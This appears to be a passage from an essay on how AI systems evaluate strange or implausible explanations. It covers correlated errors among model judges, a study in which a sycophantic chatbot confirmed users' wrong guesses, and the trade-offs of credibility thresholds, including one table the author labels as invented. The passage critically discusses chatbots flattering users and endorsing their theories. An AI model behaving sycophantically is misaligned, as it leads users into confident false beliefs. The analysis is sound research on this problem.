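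The paper's title somewhat overstates this result. The first user makes no arithmetic errors, but she is wrong about her source. The warned user correctly understands how the chatbot behaves, so probability theory limits how often she can be misled. If she starts with even odds, she can become 99% sure of the false hypothesis in at most one in 99 conversations, averaged over the levels of flattery she thought possible. Most of the protection therefore comes from understanding the source. A language model that learns from documents without allowing for why someone wrote them is closer to the first user, and improving its reasoning would not correct that mistake.

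### When the evaluator shares the generator's errors

A person can often check a suspicion against something other than what prompted it. The patient DS took his father for an impostor when he saw him but never on the telephone, so phone calls gave him separate evidence. A language model is a weaker check on another model trained on much the same web pages. If those pages included a false report, the model that proposes it as an explanation and the model that evaluates it may both have learned it.

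*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or share a developer or an architecture. But using an evaluator from another company may not help much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models that judged other models' answers were about as likely to share errors with judges from a different provider as with judges from the same one. Their results on shared developers may differ because the first paper used multiple-choice questions and the second used judgements about which answer was better.

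The average correlation between the errors of ten judges in the second paper was 0.21. By a standard formula, averaging the votes of n judges whose errors have a correlation of r is as informative as averaging those of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent judges. Ten judges are then worth about 3.5 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than 4.8. As with the six sources that one party might have planted, adding more of the same soon stops helping.

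Using a different kind of AI judge may not provide an independent check. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of judge, called a decision model. The language models made nearly all of the errors that one decision model had made confidently, even when run at higher effort. Some of these shared errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters whose scores served as the standard.

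People don't judge hypotheses entirely independently of how they form them either. A person's memory supplies both the hypotheses and the knowledge used to judge them, and Nie admits that a detector for bizarreness might therefore fail along with the prior. Whole communities have shared an error, as in the scare about a prowler with gas. But people can check a hypothesis using several senses and ask others who have had different experiences.

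An evaluator may not need different knowledge from the generator it checks if it gets separate feedback. The target evaluator for planning agents was trained partly on its own generator's proposals. It still learned to reject impossible targets because the agent's moves showed which ones it could reach. A language model that judges a report about distant events gets no such feedback. Its developers could keep a copy from before the suspect documents appeared, and that copy would not share any errors planted later. But it would also judge genuine news to be surprising.

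### Explanations that past data cannot expose

A planning agent that pursues an impossible target keeps failing to reach it, but a false explanation may produce no such failures. If it gives every past observation the same probability as the true explanation does, each likelihood ratio is 1, and even a million observations don't change the odds between the two. The program in the malign-prior argument is an extreme case, because its predictions match those of the true explanation until the one decision that matters.

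Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested people on a milder version. They showed 557 online participants the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to work out the underlying rule, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence, and between rounds a chatbot gave them three more numbers. Someone who guessed "going up by two" and then saw 8, 10, 12 could not discover the mistake, because both rules allow those numbers.

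| How the chatbot chose the numbers | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about choosing (GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as one told to confirm every guess. Sets chosen to contradict a guess may have helped less than random ones because a set such as 2, 8, 14 rules out "going up by two" but still goes up in equal steps, which suggests another rule that is too narrow. The random group also had the largest share of participants who gave no final confidence rating (16.1%), so its confidence figure is less reliable.

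Batista and Griffiths also prove that such examples bring a population of Bayesian reasoners no closer to the truth on average. Suppose two rules are equally likely, and half the users guess each one. If the chatbot gives each user examples drawn from the rule they guessed, all the users become sure of their guesses, but half of them are still wrong.

A reasoner that can choose what to observe next is in a better position than these participants, who had to accept whatever numbers the chatbot supplied, because it can look for a case where two explanations predict different things. A husband can ask the woman about something an impostor would have had no chance to study, and someone promoting an explanation would have to anticipate every such question. If two explanations always make the same predictions, accepting the wrong one does no harm. A system can therefore search for decisions that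 depend on which explanation is right and ask for help with those, as the imitator in the restaurant example does.

This doesn't work if the first decision on which the explanations differ is one that nobody can undo, and the people the AI system asks may not know the answer either. People face the same problem. If an impostor knew everything a man's wife knew, the man couldn't expose her by asking questions and would have to rely on how unlikely such an impostor is.

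### Who bears the cost of rejecting a strange truth?

Relying on a low prior also means rejecting some claims that are strange but true. When Costello and colleagues fact-checked the conspiracy theories their participants had named, they found 91% false and 2% true, with the rest in between. Suppose an AI system assesses 1,000 theories like these, of which 910 are false and 20 are true. It gives each one a credibility score from 0 to 100 and accepts those above a threshold. The error counts below are invented.

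| Threshold | False theories accepted | True theories rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 182 | 2 | 184 |
| 70 | 46 | 6 | 52 |
| 90 | 9 | 12 | 21 |

The system makes the fewest errors at the strictest threshold, but it then rejects more than half of the true theories, which are so few that they hardly affect the total. Choosing the right threshold therefore requires comparing the harm done by each kind of error. Raising the threshold from 70 to 90 prevents the system from accepting 37 false theories but makes it reject six more true ones. This is worthwhile only if rejecting a true theory does less than about six times as much harm as accepting a false one. Going from 50 to 70 is worthwhile if it does less than 34 times as much harm.

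Accepting a false explanation and rejecting a true one often harm different people. If a system accepts a false explanation, its user may act on it and harm others. Developers hear about some of these errors, because families have sued AI companies over deaths linked to chatbots and delusions. But if an employee correctly tells a system that her company is falsifying its safety records, and the system dismisses the story as far-fetched, she is the one harmed and the developer may never find out. A developer that considered only the harm to itself would probably screen such reports too strictly.

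Developers also have a reason to be too lenient, since users tend to rate replies that agree with them more highly. The two pressures may not cancel out, because a chatbot could endorse a user's theory of faster-than-light travel and still deny that a surprising event in yesterday's news happened.

Suspicion of a source does not by itself lead to the truth either. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, the warned user learned to ignore a chatbot that nearly always flattered her, but she had no other source of information, so her belief stayed close to even odds.

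Better evidence can reduce both kinds of error, so designers can do more than move the threshold. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. When it argued for a conspiracy theory, belief rose by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 without the instruction. When it argued against one, it was about as persuasive with the instruction as without it. But so few of the theories were true that we can infer little about how such an instruction would affect belief in theories that are true but implausible.

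AI systems also differ from people in how widely they share a threshold for rejecting implausible hypotheses. People's thresholds vary, so a few people may still investigate a strange truth that most dismiss. Copies of one model apply much the same threshold and may all reject that truth. Their developers can correct all the copies at once, but only after someone convinces them that a correction is needed.
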